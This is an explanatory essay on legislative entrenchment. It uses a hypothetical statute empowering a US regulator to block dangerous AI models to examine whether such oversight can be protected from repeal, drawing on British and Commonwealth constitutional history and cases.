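# Can a legislature bind its successors? Legislative entrenchment and the permanence of AI oversight

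## What it means to bind a future legislature

Legislative entrenchment is the practice of making a law harder to repeal or amend than an ordinary law. It conflicts with an old principle of British and American law that one legislature may not bind its successors. *Legislative Entrenchment*, by two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule (2002), notes that the US Supreme Court treats this principle as a constitutional axiom, then argues that the courts should drop it. Legislatures have still tried to make particular laws last. Some have written a bar on repeal into the law itself, and others have relied on procedural rules, treaties, contracts or institutions that have their own defenders.

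The question now arises for AI oversight, meaning a public body's legal powers to obtain information about advanced AI models, test them, set conditions on them or stop them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models. A majority that passes such a law may lose the next election. Can it protect the law from the majority that replaces it?

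A legislature might want the power to bind its successors because people rely more readily on a promise that the next government cannot cancel. In one of Posner and Vermeule's examples, a lender charges a government less interest if repudiating the debt would take a supermajority, a required share of votes above one half. The power troubles democrats because, as Eule (1992) argues in *Temporal Limits on Lawmaking Powers*, elections become futile if new representatives must keep the policies that earlier voters chose.

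### An example statute and the two-step repeal

Suppose that Congress passes an AI law with two parts:

- P: No developer may release an AI model that the regulator has found unacceptably dangerous.
- R: Congress may repeal or amend P only by a vote of two-thirds of each house.

An entrenching law contains a policy, P, and a repeal clause, R, which governs how a later legislature may repeal or amend the law. If R requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and every member votes, repeal takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. So 146 representatives or 34 senators could keep P in force even if every other member voted to repeal it.

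A later Congress with a bare majority against the law can still get rid of it in two steps. It first repeals R, which nothing in the statute forbids, because R protects P but not itself. P is now an ordinary law, and the same majority repeals it. The majority could put both steps into a single bill. The bill might not even need to mention R, since a new law that flatly contradicted the old one could count as an implied repeal, which follows from the inconsistency alone.

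Posner and Vermeule use a law banning bicycles in a park to illustrate the problem. Adding another clause to protect R does not help, because a later majority can repeal the new clause first, then R, then P. Their solution is a repeal clause that also covers itself, which they call R*. For the AI law it would read: "Congress may repeal or amend P, or this clause, only by a vote of two-thirds of each house." The first step of the two-step repeal, removing the clause, now also needs two-thirds, so no further clause is needed to protect it.

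Section 268 of New Zealand's Electoral Act 1993 protects six electoral provisions, including the voting age. Changing any of them requires the votes of 75 per cent of members of Parliament or a majority in a referendum. Section 268 does not protect itself. According to *Does Content Count?* (Oakley, 2024), the drafters of the 1956 original left this gap on purpose, so that no court would have to rule on whether a later Parliament could overturn the clause without the required majority. Chris Hipkins, then Leader of the House, told the public broadcaster RNZ that a government could still repeal and replace the whole Act, though he thought any government would hesitate (*Parliament cancels a reservation*, 2022).

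Israel's legislature, the Knesset, took the other course. Section 45 of its Basic Law: The Knesset is an example of R* in a working statute, since it requires the votes of eighty of the 120 members to vary "Section 44, or this section". (This is the 2008 version in the database of laws kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.) Section 46 applies the special majority to implicit as well as express changes and to all three votes on a bill, but it does not list itself among the sections it protects. Eule (1987), in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, asked what protected section 46 in an earlier version of the law, and whether it could protect itself. He wrote that "the game seems endless" if it cannot.

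Lawyers disagree about whether a repeal clause must expressly cover itself. In the *Jackson* case of 2005, judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a statute that let the House of Commons pass certain bills alone, but not a bill to prolong Parliament's own term. Three of them thought the Commons could not use the procedure to delete the exception and then prolong the term, because the exception implicitly barred reaching the same result in two steps. Oakley suggests that section 268 may carry a similar implied bar, but notes that the British statute created an additional route for passing laws and did not restrict the ordinary one. By contrast, Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* recounts a 1970 opinion on New Mexico's constitution, which allows changes to one of its sections only through a convention.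 The state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the clause containing that restriction. Because there is so little authority on either side, the drafter of an AI law should include the few words that turn R into R*.

### The last-in-time rule

Self-reference answers a puzzle of logic but does not give the earlier legislature any authority it lacked. When two statutes of equal rank conflict, courts ordinarily apply the last-in-time rule, under which the later one prevails. Alexander Hamilton defended this practice in *The Federalist* No. 78, in a passage that Eule reproduces, arguing that between acts of equal authority the latest indication of the legislature's will should prevail.

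Suppose a later Congress passes, by 51 per cent, a statute allowing developers to release any model they like. It conflicts with both P and R*, which are earlier statutes of the same rank, so under the last-in-time rule it overrides both. Careful drafting cannot prevent this, because a self-covering clause works only in a legal system that lets an earlier statute decide which of two statutes prevails. Posner and Vermeule want American law to be such a system, and would keep the last-in-time rule only as a default for earlier laws with no repeal clause. They also report a suggestion from the constitutional scholar David Strauss that if a legal system recognises entrenchment, its courts could block the two-step repeal even without self-reference, and if it does not, self-reference will not help.

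### Ways round the text

Even if R* in the example statute is valid and the courts will enforce it, a hostile majority can still deprive P of practical effect without repealing or amending it.

Posner and Vermeule list four such manoeuvres against the bicycle ban. The later legislature could redefine "bicycle" to exclude newer machines. It could order the park police to concentrate on litter, or fine any officer who tickets a cyclist. It could give ticketed cyclists a tax reduction. Or it could close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area", where a ban on bicycles in parks does not apply.

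Each has a counterpart for AI. Congress could redefine "model" to exclude systems built after a certain date, or systems that run as many cooperating agents. It could compensate developers for any penalty they pay. It could cut the regulator's staff until nobody is left to run tests, or transfer the regulator's powers to a body whose members don't want to use them. The last two do the most damage because P forbids the release of a model only if the regulator *has found* it unacceptably dangerous. If the regulator makes no findings, every release is lawful and no later statute contradicts P. An agency that depends on yearly appropriations is even more vulnerable, since a majority can defund it by not approving the money.

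Evasion of this sort is very old. Eule cites the Book of Esther, in which King Ahasuerus orders the killing of the Jews in his kingdom and regrets it, but cannot revoke an edict sealed with his ring. He issues a second edict allowing the Jews to arm themselves and strike first, and more than 75,000 people die. Eule also borrows a hypothetical from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. The US Constitution guarantees that no state shall lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but a country determined to escape the guarantee might rename the Senate the "Council of Elders" and reallocate the seats.

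Posner and Vermeule are not much troubled by the possibility of evasion through relabelling. They point out that judges often have to see through relabelling, as when they decide whether a transaction evades a tax or whether federal law displaces a state law (preemption). They also argue that if the possibility of evasion proved that legislatures could not entrench laws, it would prove that constitutions could not entrench anything either.

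This seems right as a reply to the claim that entrenchment is conceptually impossible, but it is less useful to someone who wants AI oversight to survive. A court can recognise a "recreational area" as a park. It would find it much harder to say how far a budget cut can reduce a regulator's engineering staff before it amounts to an amendment of P, or how many dangerous models a regulator must find. A drafter could widen R* to cover the definitions, the regulator's budget and the choice of agency, or copy the Israeli reference to implicit changes. But a wider clause takes more of ordinary government away from later majorities and requires judges to decide more often what counts as a change. Posner and Vermeule argue that the later legislature is bound, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute. Eule found that in practice later legislators usually get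 around an entrenched restriction, and that when they cannot, they may ignore it, confident that courts are unlikely to strike down what they do.

### Kinds of entrenchment

Entrenching clauses can require something other than a two-thirds vote in each house. Eule sorted them into four forms, each illustrated here with a version for the example statute.

| Form | Effect on later legislatures | Possible clause for the AI law |
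|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No power to repeal, at any time or by any procedure | Congress may never repeal P. |
| Procedural | Repeal only in a prescribed manner and form | Congress may repeal P only by two-thirds of each house. |
| Transitory | No change for a fixed period | Congress may not repeal P before 2040. |
| Preconditional | Change only after a specified event | Congress may repeal P only after an expert panel certifies that AI developers can reliably control their models. |

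In Eule's most ambitious example of transitory entrenchment, the lawgiver Solon commanded that the constitution of Athens stay unaltered for a hundred years. Eule admitted that the categories are rough. For example, a rule that a later law must name the statute it repeals could count as procedural, because it governs the form of the repeal, or as preconditional, because it makes express words a condition of change.

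All four aim to forbid something that a simple majority could otherwise do. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, calls this hard entrenchment, meaning a legal bar that a simple majority in a later legislature cannot lawfully overcome. Soft entrenchment makes repeal slower or harder but still lets a simple majority do it. Doran doubts that hard entrenchment exists in federal statutes, but soft entrenchment is pervasive. He divides soft entrenchment into deliberate and incidental kinds. The incidental kind is a by-product of the committees, debate rules and agenda powers that any legislature needs to function.

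Doran's main example of deliberate soft entrenchment is the Budget Control Act of 2011, in which Congress capped discretionary spending for the next ten years and backed the caps with automatic cuts. A later majority could lift the caps, but it would have to vote openly to do so. Later majorities voted in 2013, 2015 and 2018 to relax the caps, each time for two years. On Doran's account, a deliberate obstacle like this binds a later Congress only as far as that Congress chooses to treat itself as bound.

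If the two-step repeal is lawful, the plain repeal clause R fails as hard entrenchment, but it may still have some effect as soft entrenchment. A lawyer argued this about section 268 before New Zealand's Supreme Court, in a transcript on the Courts of New Zealand website. Because the section does not cover itself, the lawyer said, Parliament can always make the change it wants in the end, but it "must directly confront what it is doing." Members who would weaken an AI law through an obscure amendment might be less willing to vote first to remove its protection. How much less willing depends on politics, and the budget caps are not an encouraging precedent.

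A legislature can also protect a policy without formally barring its repeal, by changing who benefits from it, who has power or who decides. This is functional entrenchment, part of the broader category of political entrenchment that Levinson and Sachs discuss alongside formal entrenchment.

### Sunset clauses and inertia

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Posner and Vermeule call it the mirror image of an entrenching clause. The comparison is right in that an entrenching clause stops a later legislature from ending a law by repeal, while a sunset clause stops it from keeping a law by doing nothing. But the two clauses place very different burdens on a later simple majority. If the AI law expired in 2030, a bare majority of each house could pass it again by the ordinary route, whereas if a valid R* protected the law, a bare majority could not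 repeal it.

Ordinary laws lie between these two. They stay in force until a legislature repeals them, and most survive for reasons that have little to do with attempts to entrench them. Doran observes that a new Congress has limited time and usually finds existing law tolerable enough to leave alone while members pursue their own agenda. A repeal bill must also pass both houses and survive a possible presidential veto. These hurdles protect existing laws too, but Doran does not count them as legislative entrenchment because the Constitution imposes them and Congress cannot remove them.

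The example statute would therefore have some protection even without R. That protection is strongest against a majority that is indifferent to AI and busy with other things, and much weaker against one that won its seats by promising to abolish the regulator.

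## Parliamentary sovereignty and the British form of the principle

In Britain, the rule against binding a successor follows from parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that no legal authority is above Parliament. Britain has no codified constitution that limits Parliament. If Parliament passed the example statute, a court deciding whether to enforce the repeal clause could rely only on other statutes and judge-made principles.

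The ninth of William Blackstone's ten rules for reading statutes, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), is that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not", where "derogatory from" means "taking away from". His example was a statute from Henry VII's reign promising that nobody would be condemned for treason for helping the king who actually held the throne. The ordinary courts had to honour this promise, but a later Parliament could still condemn such a person by attainder, an Act declaring someone guilty. Blackstone's reason was that the legislature recognises "no superior upon earth", and an earlier legislature would be its superior if earlier laws could bind the present one.

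He also borrowed an argument from Cicero, who thought it pointless for a law to forbid its own repeal, because repealing the law also repeals the prohibition. On this view, the two-step repeal is unnecessary. But the argument assumes that the later legislature may repeal the law, which an entrenching legislature denies.

A. V. Dicey gave the standard modern statement of parliamentary sovereignty in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, first published in 1885. He wrote that Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever", and that no other person or body has the right under English law to set its legislation aside. Dicey accepted that Parliaments had tried to bind their successors, but wrote that "the endeavour has always ended in failure".

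Sovereignty in this legal sense belongs to Parliament, not to the voters. Dicey cited the Septennial Act of 1716 as proof. Ministers feared the coming election, so a Parliament chosen for three years extended its own term to seven, and the extension was legally valid. The British doctrine therefore has a different basis from Eule's argument about elections, since it would protect a Parliament that had just postponed an election as fully as a newly elected one.

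### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs:

1. Parliament is sovereign, meaning that it can make or repeal any law.
2. A sovereign legislature has no legal superior.
3. If an earlier Parliament could bind the present one, it would be the present one's superior.
4. Therefore no earlier Parliament can bind the present one.

Step 3 is harder to accept than it looks. A tenant who signs a five-year lease is bound next year by a choice made this year, but nobody would call this year's tenant the superior of next year's. Blackstone finds a superior only because he treats each Parliament as a separate body. Yet if the Parliaments are separate and equal, their equality does not explain why the later one should win. He needs his seventh rule to explain that: "an old statute gives place to a new one", which is the last-in-time rule that an entrenching Parliament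 is trying to displace.

A defender of Blackstone could answer that a lease binds the tenant because the tenant is subject to the law of contract, whereas Parliament is subject to no higher law. This answer works only if the only rules about Parliament's powers are those Parliament enacts. Two twentieth-century lawyers, H. W. R. Wade and H. L. A. Hart, thought there was a rule about those powers that Parliament had not enacted.

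In *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty* (1955), Wade argued that all legislation depends on the courts' obedience to Acts of Parliament, which he called an "ultimate political fact". Parliament's authority cannot come from a statute, because a statute conferring the power to legislate would have to assume that power already existed, a point Wade took from an earlier jurist, John Salmond. Nor can Parliament change the courts' obedience by legislating, since the next Parliament could repeal any Act meant to do so. Only the courts can change it, by giving their obedience to something else, and Wade called such a change a revolution.

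### Two kinds of omnipotence

Step 1 is also ambiguous. If Parliament can make any law, can it make a law that limits Parliament? If it can't, there is one law it is unable to make. If it can, then once it has done so there will be other laws it is unable to make. Hart compared this in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the old puzzle about whether an omnipotent God could destroy his own omnipotence, and he named the two possibilities:

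- Under **continuing omnipotence**, every Parliament has full power at every moment, so none can reduce the power of a later one.
- Under **self-embracing omnipotence**, Parliament's full power includes the power to limit itself for good, and it can use that power only once on any subject.

Suppose Parliament passes a British version of the AI law in 2027, with the self-covering clause R*, and a bare majority passes a contrary Act in 2031. The 2031 Act prevails under continuing omnipotence. It is invalid under self-embracing omnipotence, because the 2027 Parliament permanently gave up the power to legislate on this subject by bare majority.

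Hart argued that both ideas are coherent and that calling Parliament "sovereign" does not settle which one applies. That depends on what he called the rule of recognition, the test that officials use to tell what counts as law. Officials rarely write this rule down, but as he explains in the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, it shows in their general practice of identifying laws. So whether Parliament can bind itself is a question of fact about British judges and officials, and Hart thought that their practice in his day clearly favoured continuing omnipotence.

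Blackstone's conclusion may therefore be correct as a description of British law even though his argument does not prove it. This matters to anyone drafting an AI law, because a rule that rests on practice rather than logic can change. On Hart's account, a court might face a question that existing practice did not settle, and its answer would become law if other officials accepted it. He remarked that in such cases "all that succeeds is success". Parliament could pass R* in the hope that judges would come to accept it, but it could not make them do so. No British court seems to have faced a Westminster statute that requires a special majority for its own repeal, so the evidence about how courts would respond comes from weaker clauses.

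### Implied repeal

The usual authorities are two slum-clearance cases from the 1930s, which Lord Justice Laws set out in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2003). A 1919 Act set the rules for compensating owners whose land a public authority took compulsorily. Under section 7, inconsistent provisions in other Acts "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The words "cease to have" suit Acts already in force, while "shall not have" could be read as covering future ones. The Housing Act 1925 then set a less generous measure of compensation for slum clearance, and owners argued that the 1919 rules still prevailed.

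They lost both cases. In *Vauxhall Estates* (1932), Mr Justice Avory wrote that he would hold that no Act can effectively forbid a future Act to interfere with it, and that an inconsistent later Act repeals the earlier one by implication. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Ellen Street Estates* (1934). Lord Justice Maugham went further, saying that the legislature could not "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation".

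The 1919 Act was a poor test of entrenchment. It required no special majority or referendum, and the judges could have reached the same result by reading section 7 as covering only earlier Acts. Maugham's remark about form therefore went well beyond the facts, which leaves more room for argument over manner-and-form rules than his wording suggests. But under these cases, a drafter clearly cannot protect P merely by writing that no later Act shall affect it.

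### Constitutional statutes

Seventy years later Lord Justice Laws made an exception. Steven Thoburn, a Sunderland greengrocer, was prosecuted for using scales that weighed in pounds. Ministers had used the European Communities Act 1972 to make the regulations he was prosecuted under. That Act gave European law effect in Britain and let ministers amend other statutes to comply with it. Thoburn's lawyer argued that the Weights and Measures Act 1985, which allowed traders to use pounds or kilograms, had impliedly repealed the ministers' power to remove that choice because it was the later Act.

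Laws rejected this because the two Acts did not conflict. A power to amend future statutes is not inconsistent with the statutes it may amend. That was enough to decide the point, but he went on in case he was wrong. The council's lawyers had argued that European law had entrenched itself in Britain through the 1972 Act. He replied that Parliament cannot forbid express or implied repeal, or dictate the manner and form of later legislation, because, being sovereign, "it cannot abandon its sovereignty."

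Although Parliament could not restrict implied repeal, judges could, because it was a doctrine of the common law, which judges make. Lord Justice Laws divided statutes into ordinary and constitutional ones. A constitutional statute either shapes the legal relationship between citizen and state "in some general, overarching manner" or enlarges or reduces fundamental constitutional rights. His examples included Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights of 1689, the Act of Union with Scotland, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972 Act itself. A court should treat a later statute as repealing one of these only if the later statute's words show that Parliament actually intended the repeal, either expressly or so specifically that no other inference is possible. If the words do not show this, a minister's explanation in debate is not enough.

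*Constitutional Statutes*, an article on the idea's origins, records how new it was. The constitutional scholar Adam Tomkins credited Laws with inventing the expression for this purpose, and David Feldman observed that Laws cited no authority for ranking Acts in this way. But Trevor Allan told a parliamentary committee that it was "a very modest change" to the rule on implied repeal. Both descriptions seem fair. Judges had not ranked statutes like this before, but a simple majority can still repeal any of them if it uses clear enough words. Parliament repealed the 1972 Act this way in 2018, when it legislated to leave the European Union.

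The Supreme Court has drawn on the idea without fully adopting Laws's test. In *H v Lord Advocate* (2012) Lord Hope wrote that only an express provision could override the Scotland Act 1998, because the settlement it contained was fundamental and constitutional. In the first *Miller* case (2017), on who could start Britain's withdrawal from the European Union, the majority accepted that the 1972 Act had a constitutional character and cited *Thoburn*.

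In the *Allister* case of 2023, the court gave constitutional statutes less protection. Article VI of the 1800 Acts of Union with Ireland put Irish and British subjects on the same footing in trade. Unionist politicians argued that the Northern Ireland Protocol, the province's trading arrangement after Brexit, broke that guarantee, and that Parliament could not override the Acts without express or specific words because they were constitutional statutes. The legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) described the court as "unimpressed". The court called the debate about constitutional statutes academic, since Parliament had already provided that other enactments took effect subject to the withdrawal agreement.

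That provision did not name the Acts of Union. On the strictest reading of *Thoburn*, a later Parliament would have to show that it had the particular constitutional statute in mind. In *Allister*, however, a general override was enough, so the protection *Thoburn* gives constitutional statutes looks weaker.

The AI law might not qualify as a constitutional statute. P regulates companies that release models. It does not alter the general relationship between citizen and state, and it is hard to describe as a fundamental right. A broader statute, such as one giving every citizen a right not to be subject to unexamined AI decisions by the government, would have a better chance. Parliament could not secure the status by putting the word "constitutional" in the title, because Laws reserved the classification to the courts. Even if the AI law did qualify, a later majority could override it with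 the sentence "This Act has effect despite anything in the AI Act 2027." The status would still be a form of soft entrenchment, because it would prevent accidental repeal and force opponents to act openly.

### How long "for ever" lasted

The Acts of Union are the closest thing to a long-run test of what happens when a legislature declares a law permanent. The English and Scottish parliaments each passed legislation for the union of 1707 and declared that parts of it would last forever. Parts of the Acts of 1800, which joined Great Britain and Ireland from the start of 1801, were also declared to last forever.

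| Provision | Claimed duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Union of England and Scotland | For ever | Still in force |
| Presbyterian government of the Church of Scotland | For ever | Survives, though Parliament altered how the Church chose ministers in 1712 |
| Scotland's four universities | For ever | All four still exist |
| Religious test for Scottish professors | "In all time coming" | Mostly removed in 1853, after 146 years; ended for the rest in 1932 |
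| Union of Great Britain and Ireland | For ever | Most of Ireland left in 1922, after 121 years |
| United Church of England and Ireland | "In full force for ever" | Parliament legislated to end it in 1869, after 68 years |

The religious test for university teachers shows how this happens in practice. *The Act of Security*, passed by the Scottish Parliament and made part of the union, required them to subscribe to the Presbyterian Confession of Faith, and the union legislation made this a fundamental condition. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Elcho moved, without explanation, the main stage of the 1853 bill to relax the test. Sir Robert Inglis protested that it was one of the most important measures the House had ever decided, but it passed by the ordinary procedure. When an Irish MP asked in 1899 whether the test still applied, the minister replied, according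 to Hansard, that it survived only for chairs of theology. The Universities (Scotland) Act 1932 then removed the old declaration for principals and professors.

Dicey used this history, together with that of the Irish Church, to show that one sovereign legislature cannot restrain another. It certainly shows that the words "for ever" did not stop later majorities. Much the same words protected the Irish Church, which lasted 68 years after the union, and the Church of Scotland, which still exists. The Scottish church probably survived because it had a large membership and was bound up with national identity, whereas most Irish people did not belong to their established church. Blackstone denied that Parliament could bind its successors, but a few pages later he warned that altering either national church would "greatly endanger the union". He was describing a political danger and did not suggest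 that the courts would strike down the alteration.

Some Scottish judges have been less willing to accept that the Acts of Union are ordinary law. In *MacCormick v Lord Advocate* (1953), a dispute over the new Queen's title of Elizabeth the Second, Lord Cooper called unlimited parliamentary sovereignty "a distinctively English principle" with no counterpart in Scottish constitutional law. The English and Scottish parliaments had both ended in 1707, and he saw no reason why the new one should have inherited only the English parliament's powers. This avoids the no-superior argument, because the limit would come from the agreement that created Parliament, not from an earlier Parliament. But Lord Cooper's remarks did not decide the case, and no Scottish court has held an Act of Parliament invalid for breaching the union. His reasoning could not be used to entrench an AI law, because an existing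 Parliament would pass it.

### The Fixed-term Parliaments Act

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 scheduled general elections every five years and allowed an early one in only two cases. The House of Commons could vote for one by a two-thirds majority of all its seats, or 434 out of 650. It could also vote no confidence in the government and then fail to support a government within fourteen days. In 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, used the first route and got far more votes than she needed.

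Boris Johnson tried three times in the autumn of 2019 to call an early election under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which required a two-thirds vote, and failed each time. On 28 October, with the Labour opposition abstaining, he won by 299 votes to 70 but was 135 votes short of two-thirds of all MPs. The next day the government introduced a short bill fixing an election for 12 December. As an ordinary bill, it needed only a simple majority, and it became law within two days. The Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019 authorised one election outside the two-thirds rule and left the 2011 Act in place.

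MPs and officials treated a simple majority as sufficient in law, which on Hart's account is evidence of the rule they accept. The episode does not show a bare majority overpowering a determined minority, because Labour supported the bill in the end and 438 MPs voted for it, four more than the old threshold. The Act was not fully entrenched, since its two-thirds requirement applied to a motion of one House and not to its own amendment or repeal. It did work as soft entrenchment while it lasted. Johnson could not have an election on the date he first wanted, and the bill, unlike a motion, had to pass the House of Lords and could be amended on the way.

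The 2011 Act was meant to restrain every future prime minister, but it lasted about ten and a half years. Both main parties promised in 2019 to repeal it, and Parliament did so in March 2022. Peers tried to keep a requirement that the Commons vote before any early election, but MPs rejected it by 292 votes to 217 and the Lords gave way.

The one-off Act is a more worrying precedent for AI oversight than the repeal. Suppose a British law required two-thirds of MPs to approve the release of any model the regulator had found dangerous. A government with a majority of one could leave that law untouched and pass a single-clause Act permitting the release of one named model. It would not have to defend abolishing the regulator, and it could do the same for the next model.

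## Rules on how a later law must be passed

The repeal clause in the example statute only raises the number of votes needed for repeal, so a later legislature can still reach any result. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, who published *The Law and the Constitution* in 1933, is the writer most associated with the manner-and-form theory, which treats this difference as important. It holds that a legislature may not forbid its successors to reach a result, but may change the procedure for making law.

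Courts recognise an Act only when both houses have passed a bill and the monarch has assented. If every MP, every peer and the King signed a letter permitting the release of a dangerous model, no court would treat the letter as an Act. So a legal rule must define what counts as legislating before Parliament can legislate at all. Jennings placed that rule in the common law, which Parliament can change. Parliament could therefore provide that a bill to weaken the AI law becomes an Act only with the votes of two-thirds of each house. A bill that got 51 per cent would then fail for the same reason as the letter. Parliament would keep all its power over AI, since it could still repeal the law at any time with enough votes. Oakley summarises the theory as being about what Parliament is, rather than whether it can bind itself.

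Wade agreed that the rule for identifying Acts of Parliament belongs to the common law, but thought it was the one common-law rule that Parliament could not change. In his view only the courts could change it, so a simple majority could still repeal an Act that required a two-thirds majority for its own repeal.

Supporters of Jennings could point to the Parliament Act 1911, which lets the Commons and the monarch make certain laws without the Lords. Judges enforce those laws, so a statute seems to have changed what judges accept as an Act. Wade answered that laws made this way were delegated legislation, like the regulations a minister makes under powers in an Act. Another reply to Wade is that if judges decide what counts as an Act, as he himself held, they could decide to enforce a two-thirds rule.

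Jennings's theory also needs a point at which a procedural rule becomes a prohibition, but it does not supply one. A rule that Parliament must wait two months before repealing a law is clearly procedural. But if repeal took 99 per cent of the votes, two members of a 120-seat house could keep the law in force for ever. The legal philosopher Jeffrey Goldsworthy, as Oakley reports, would allow procedural rules only if they leave Parliament's full power intact. He thinks that supermajority and referendum requirements reduce that power, so courts should not enforce them.

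### New South Wales, 1931 and 1932

In 1929 the New South Wales parliament, under a conservative government, added section 7A to the state's Constitution Act. The section barred any bill to abolish the upper house, the Legislative Council, from going to the Governor for royal assent until a majority of voters had approved it in a referendum. Subsection 6 applied the same rule to any bill repealing section 7A, making the section an example of R*. Labor, which wanted to abolish the Council, won the 1930 election. Both houses then passed one bill repealing section 7A and another abolishing the Council, and ministers intended to send both for assent without a referendum. Two members of the Council sued to stop them.

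They won in the state's Supreme Court and then, by three votes to two, in the High Court of Australia (*Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan*, 1931). The government appealed to the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from Britain's colonies and dominions, and lost there too.

The decisive law was the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, a British statute that ranked above any law the state could pass. Section 5 gave a colonial legislature full power to make laws about its own "constitution, powers, and procedure", provided it passed them "in such manner and form" as the law in force in the colony required. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), the Privy Council held that section 7A imposed such a requirement, so the legislature had no power to repeal it until the voters approved.

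Two of the High Court judges looked beyond the 1865 Act. Mr Justice Dixon asked what would happen if the British Parliament passed a similar clause. He thought the courts would have to declare it unlawful to present a repeal bill for assent before the voters had approved it. If the bill received assent anyway, judges might have to ask whether the supreme legislative power had really acted "in the manner required for its authentic expression", but he did not say how they should answer. Mr Justice McTiernan, who dissented, warned that a legislature able to demand the voters' consent could equally demand the consent of any other outsiders. His warning would apply to a version of the AI law that required an expert panel's certificate for repeal.

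In the same case, Mr Justice Starke gave a real example of a two-step repeal, quoting the scholar Berriedale Keith on Queensland. A two-thirds rule there protected the upper house but not itself, and in 1908 the legislature removed the rule first. Section 7A did protect itself, and it lasted. When a later Labor government held the referendum in 1961, voters rejected abolition, and the Council still sits.

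### South Africa, 1952 to 1957

The South Africa Act 1909, the British statute that created the Union of South Africa, protected the voting rights of "Coloured" men (the official term for men of mixed ancestry) in the Cape. The Union's Parliament could remove those rights only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. In 1951 the National Party government, which was building apartheid, moved these voters to a separate roll by simple majorities in each house sitting separately.

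The government had a respectable argument. In 1931 Britain had freed the dominion parliaments from the control of British statutes, and in 1937 South Africa's highest court had accepted that the Union Parliament could adopt any procedure it liked. The court reversed that position in *Harris*. All five judges held the new Act invalid on 20 March 1952, according to *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*, a history on a South African website about liberalism. The case digest *Minister of the Interior v Harris* records that they distinguished what Parliament may do by legislating from what its component parts must do to legislate. The Union Parliament was sovereign, but for this purpose it consisted of both houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority.

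The prime minister, D. F. Malan, announced the same day that the country would not accept the position. Parliament then made itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down too. Malan's successor, J. G. Strijdom, got the two-thirds majority by enlarging the Senate. Under the South Africa Act, an ordinary majority could change the Senate's size and the way its members were chosen, so in 1955 Parliament increased it from 48 seats to 89 and rewrote the election rules. The National Party took 77 of the 89. The government also enlarged the court that would hear any challenge. In 1956 a joint sitting produced the two-thirds vote, and the following year the enlarged court upheld the result with one dissent.

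The two-thirds rule delayed the removal of these voters by about five years, then failed even though no one had repealed it. A supermajority clause has to protect the membership of the voting body as well as the threshold.

### Ceylon, 1964

Britain issued the constitution of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1946 as an Order in Council, a law made by the Crown. To limit politicians' influence over the courts, section 55 gave an independent commission the power to appoint judges. Parliament could amend the constitution only if two-thirds of all members of the lower house voted for the bill and the Speaker certified the vote. In 1958 Parliament set up tribunals to try bribery cases and let the Governor-General choose their members on a minister's advice. The bill did not have the Speaker's certificate. One of the tribunals sentenced a man named Ranasinghe to prison, and he challenged its right to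 try him.

The Privy Council ruled for Ranasinghe in *The Bribery Commissioner v. Ranasinghe* (1964), holding that a legislature cannot "ignore the conditions of law-making" in the instrument that regulates its power. It applied this rule to Ceylon's Parliament while accepting that the Parliament was sovereign. The judges reasoned that a parliament remains sovereign when a bill falls short of the required majority, whether the vote is tied or the bill wins 55 per cent and needs two-thirds. This reasoning is very close to Jennings's theory. The judgment also ruled out implied repeal, because a law that merely contradicted the constitution needed the Speaker's certificate as much as one that openly amended it.

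The Speaker's certificate let judges in Ceylon check how a law had been passed simply by looking for the Speaker's signature on the original bill. A British court would find such a check harder, because judges in Britain have traditionally refused to look behind the official text of an Act to see how Parliament passed it. The Privy Council noted that they had never needed to, since no governing instrument in Britain lays down how legislation must be passed. The drafter of an AI law could copy Ceylon's method by requiring a certificate on any bill that repeals or weakens P.

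### The remarks in Jackson

In the fourth case, from Westminster, supporters of fox-hunting challenged the Hunting Act 2004, which the Commons had passed without the Lords' consent under the Parliament Acts. The 1911 Act had let the Lords delay most bills for about two years, and a second Act in 1949 cut this to about one. The challengers argued that the 1949 Act was invalid because the Commons had used the 1911 procedure to pass it. Their main ground was Wade's answer to Jennings, that laws made this way are only delegated legislation. The law lords rejected this argument in *Jackson and others v. Her Majesty's Attorney General* (2005). They held that laws made under the 1911 Act are full Acts of Parliament, so supporters of Jennings could again cite that Act as a counterexample.

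Two of the nine judges went further. Lord Steyn thought that Parliament could require a two-thirds vote in both houses for a specific purpose, and that nobody could disregard this redefinition of Parliament. Baroness Hale did not decide the question, but she reasoned that if Parliament can redefine itself downwards, by dispensing with the Lords, it may also be able to redefine itself upwards, by requiring a special majority or a referendum.

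These remarks did not decide the case, and Goldsworthy's work shows a weakness in Baroness Hale's comparison. The 1911 Act left the ordinary route for making law open, whereas an upward redefinition would close it. The dispute between the two sides is about whether Parliament can do that.

| Case | Special procedure | Who laid it down | Did a higher law make it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trethowan* | Referendum before abolishing the upper house | The state legislature | Yes, the British Act of 1865 |
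| *Harris* | Two-thirds of both houses sitting together | The British Parliament | Yes, the South Africa Act 1909 |
| *Ranasinghe* | Two-thirds of the lower house, with a certificate | The British Crown | Yes, the 1946 Order in Council |
| *Jackson* | Commons alone, after a delay | The British Parliament, for itself | No, but the procedure was an optional extra |

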